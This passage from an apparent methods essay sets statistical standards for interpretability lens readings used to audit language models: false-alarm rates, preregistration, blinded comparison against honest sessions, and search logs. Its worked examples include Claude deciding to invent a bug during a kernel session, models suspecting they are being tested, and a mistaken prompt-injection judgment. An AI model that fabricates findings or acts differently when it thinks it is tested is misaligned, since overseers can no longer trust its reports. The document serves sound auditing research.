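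Taylor and colleagues also think the salmon study's only figure misled readers. It showed the uncorrected result, while the corrected result was only in the text, and many people came away believing that fMRI itself is unreliable. Their examples are persuasive demonstrations, but they don't test whether readers who see the faded maps draw more accurate conclusions.

A lens grid that prints only the top word in each cell is the equivalent of a blank area, because it hides a word ranked second as completely as one ranked 50,000th. The viewer that Gurnee and colleagues built for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* can already plot a pinned word's rank across all layers as a line. In the invented study, the researcher could plot these lines for the intermediate word and its control on all 200 questions. Readers would then see whether the 120 misses fell just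 short of the cut-off, which would suggest that it was too strict, or far short of it.

### When a reading counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about how many of these precautions a reading needs before it counts as evidence. Nanda takes a permissive view in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda would run the J-lens early in an investigation and treat a suggestive reading as some evidence, though not conclusive. For example, signs in the lens that a model suspected a test would moderately raise Nanda's estimate of the probability that it did. Nanda also values several unreliable tools, because they can confirm one another. In one case that greatly impressed Nanda, the J-lens showed that Claude had taken some search results for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model), which Nanda would not have thought of from reading the prompt.

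Méloux and colleagues are stricter. They compare an interpretability claim without a measure of uncertainty to a clinical trial without confidence intervals, and they apply the same standard to methods that people adopt for their practical usefulness. Without a null model, a test of usefulness can also produce false findings.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Méloux and colleagues say that their framework isn't meant for exploratory work. Nanda considers the J-lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for checking them, and wants more data on its false positives. The remaining dispute is whether a reading should change anyone's mind before its error rate is known. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding something, and treats an alarming word as multiplying the odds by 4. The probability rises to 50%. If the true factor is 1.6, as in the invented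 study, it should rise only to 29%. Without the false-alarm rate, the auditor can't tell which factor is right.

Either figure, 29% or 50%, justifies a closer look when the aim is to decide what to examine next, and requiring an error rate first would discard leads that take minutes to check. The stricter standard of requiring one is right when the reading will support an accusation or a decision to release a model, because the difference between 29% and 50% matters there. Measuring error rates requires cases where the truth is known, such as those in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. That study reports an AUC, which doesn't give the false-alarm rate an auditor needs at a particular cut-off.

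The table sets out a minimum report for each purpose.

| | Exploratory use | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Every lens, layer band, position, word list and cut-off tried, including those that showed nothing | The analysis in the frozen plan, with dated changes |
| Prompts | The number read, and the reason for showing these ones | New prompts, and exclusions that don't depend on the readings |
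| Comparison | A few random grids and at least one prompt without the concept | A matched control or twin for every prompt |
| Numbers | Hits, and how many readings the search covered | Effect size, interval, p-value and false-alarm rate at the stated cut-off |
| Conclusion | A hint, and the test that could refute it | A readout, content or use claim, and the explanations still open |
| Files | The log of searches | Plan, code, prompts and the scores of all tested words, hits or not |

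Researchers most often leave out the first row of the exploratory column. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers report how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested along the way and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Experiments on models take so little effort that researchers can run a very large search without any sign of it appearing in the final paper. The confirmation column takes less work than it appears to, because researchers can estimate most of the uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored.

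### Auditing a single incident

An auditor investigating one incident has only one transcript, so they can't explore on 100 prompts and test on 200. They have usually read the transcript before running the lens. In the kernel session where "panic" appeared as Claude decided to invent a bug, for instance, everyone reading the lens output already knew what the model did next.

The auditor can still create comparisons, ideally honest sessions about the same bug. The auditor can also run the incident's exact text through a different model, such as an earlier version without the suspected problem. Sutradhar and Roger did something similar in their study of false facts. When the original model would not have accepted a false fact, they had it read text written by the model that did, so that differences in the text could not explain differences in the word lists. If "panic" also appears in the earlier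 version's word list at the same comma, the text alone is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the earlier version is reading words it might never have written.

Sampling many continuations from just before the decision shows roughly how often the model invents a bug. If it does so in 30 of 100 continuations, the original incident was not a fluke. But the readings up to that point are the same in all 100 because the text is the same, so they can't show what distinguishes the 30 from the rest.

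Blinded reading keeps the auditor's knowledge of the outcome from biasing the interpretation. A colleague prints the word lists from the incident and from 19 honest sessions, shuffles them and asks a reader to pick the one that most suggests deception. If nothing sets the incident apart, the reader has a one in 20 chance of picking it, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. Lowering the p-value takes more honest sessions, not more readers, because if the incident has the most alarming words by chance, every reader will pick it. Adding readers only shows whether the lists are clear enough for people to agree on. All 20 sessions also have to cover the same subject, or words like "kernel" will reveal which list came from the incident.

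Language models can do the reading, but the results can depend on which reader is used. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of training models to judge whether they have enough evidence, used two model sessions to rate answers without being told which training had produced them. In the placebo condition, the sessions rated 5.0% of the answers correct, while an automatic rubric accepted 56.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the labels, because the scoring methods also differed. The two sessions agreed on all 160 answers in one set, but the researchers didn't record which models they used, so it is unclear whether the second session was an independent check or a repeat of the first.

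The third tool is a search log, which records every cell the auditor opens, every word they pin, and every lens and cut-off they try. It should start before the first reading, and ideally the viewer should write it automatically, because people forget searches that turn up nothing. The log matters even more when an AI does the searching. Nanda suggests giving a language model the top ten words from every cell and asking what stands out. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens read at 25 layers, that is half a million words, and the auditor has to report that number even if the model's answer includes only "panic".

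The auditor can then report, for example, that "panic" was in the top ten at the comma where the model changed course, and also at the matching point in three of 19 honest sessions about the same bug. Counting the incident itself, that is four sessions in 20, which gives a p-value of 0.2. If, according to the log, the auditor found the word by scanning the whole transcript, 0.2 is too low unless the auditor searched the honest sessions just as widely. This result wouldn't support the claim that the model panicked, but it could justify spending an afternoon collecting more honest sessions.
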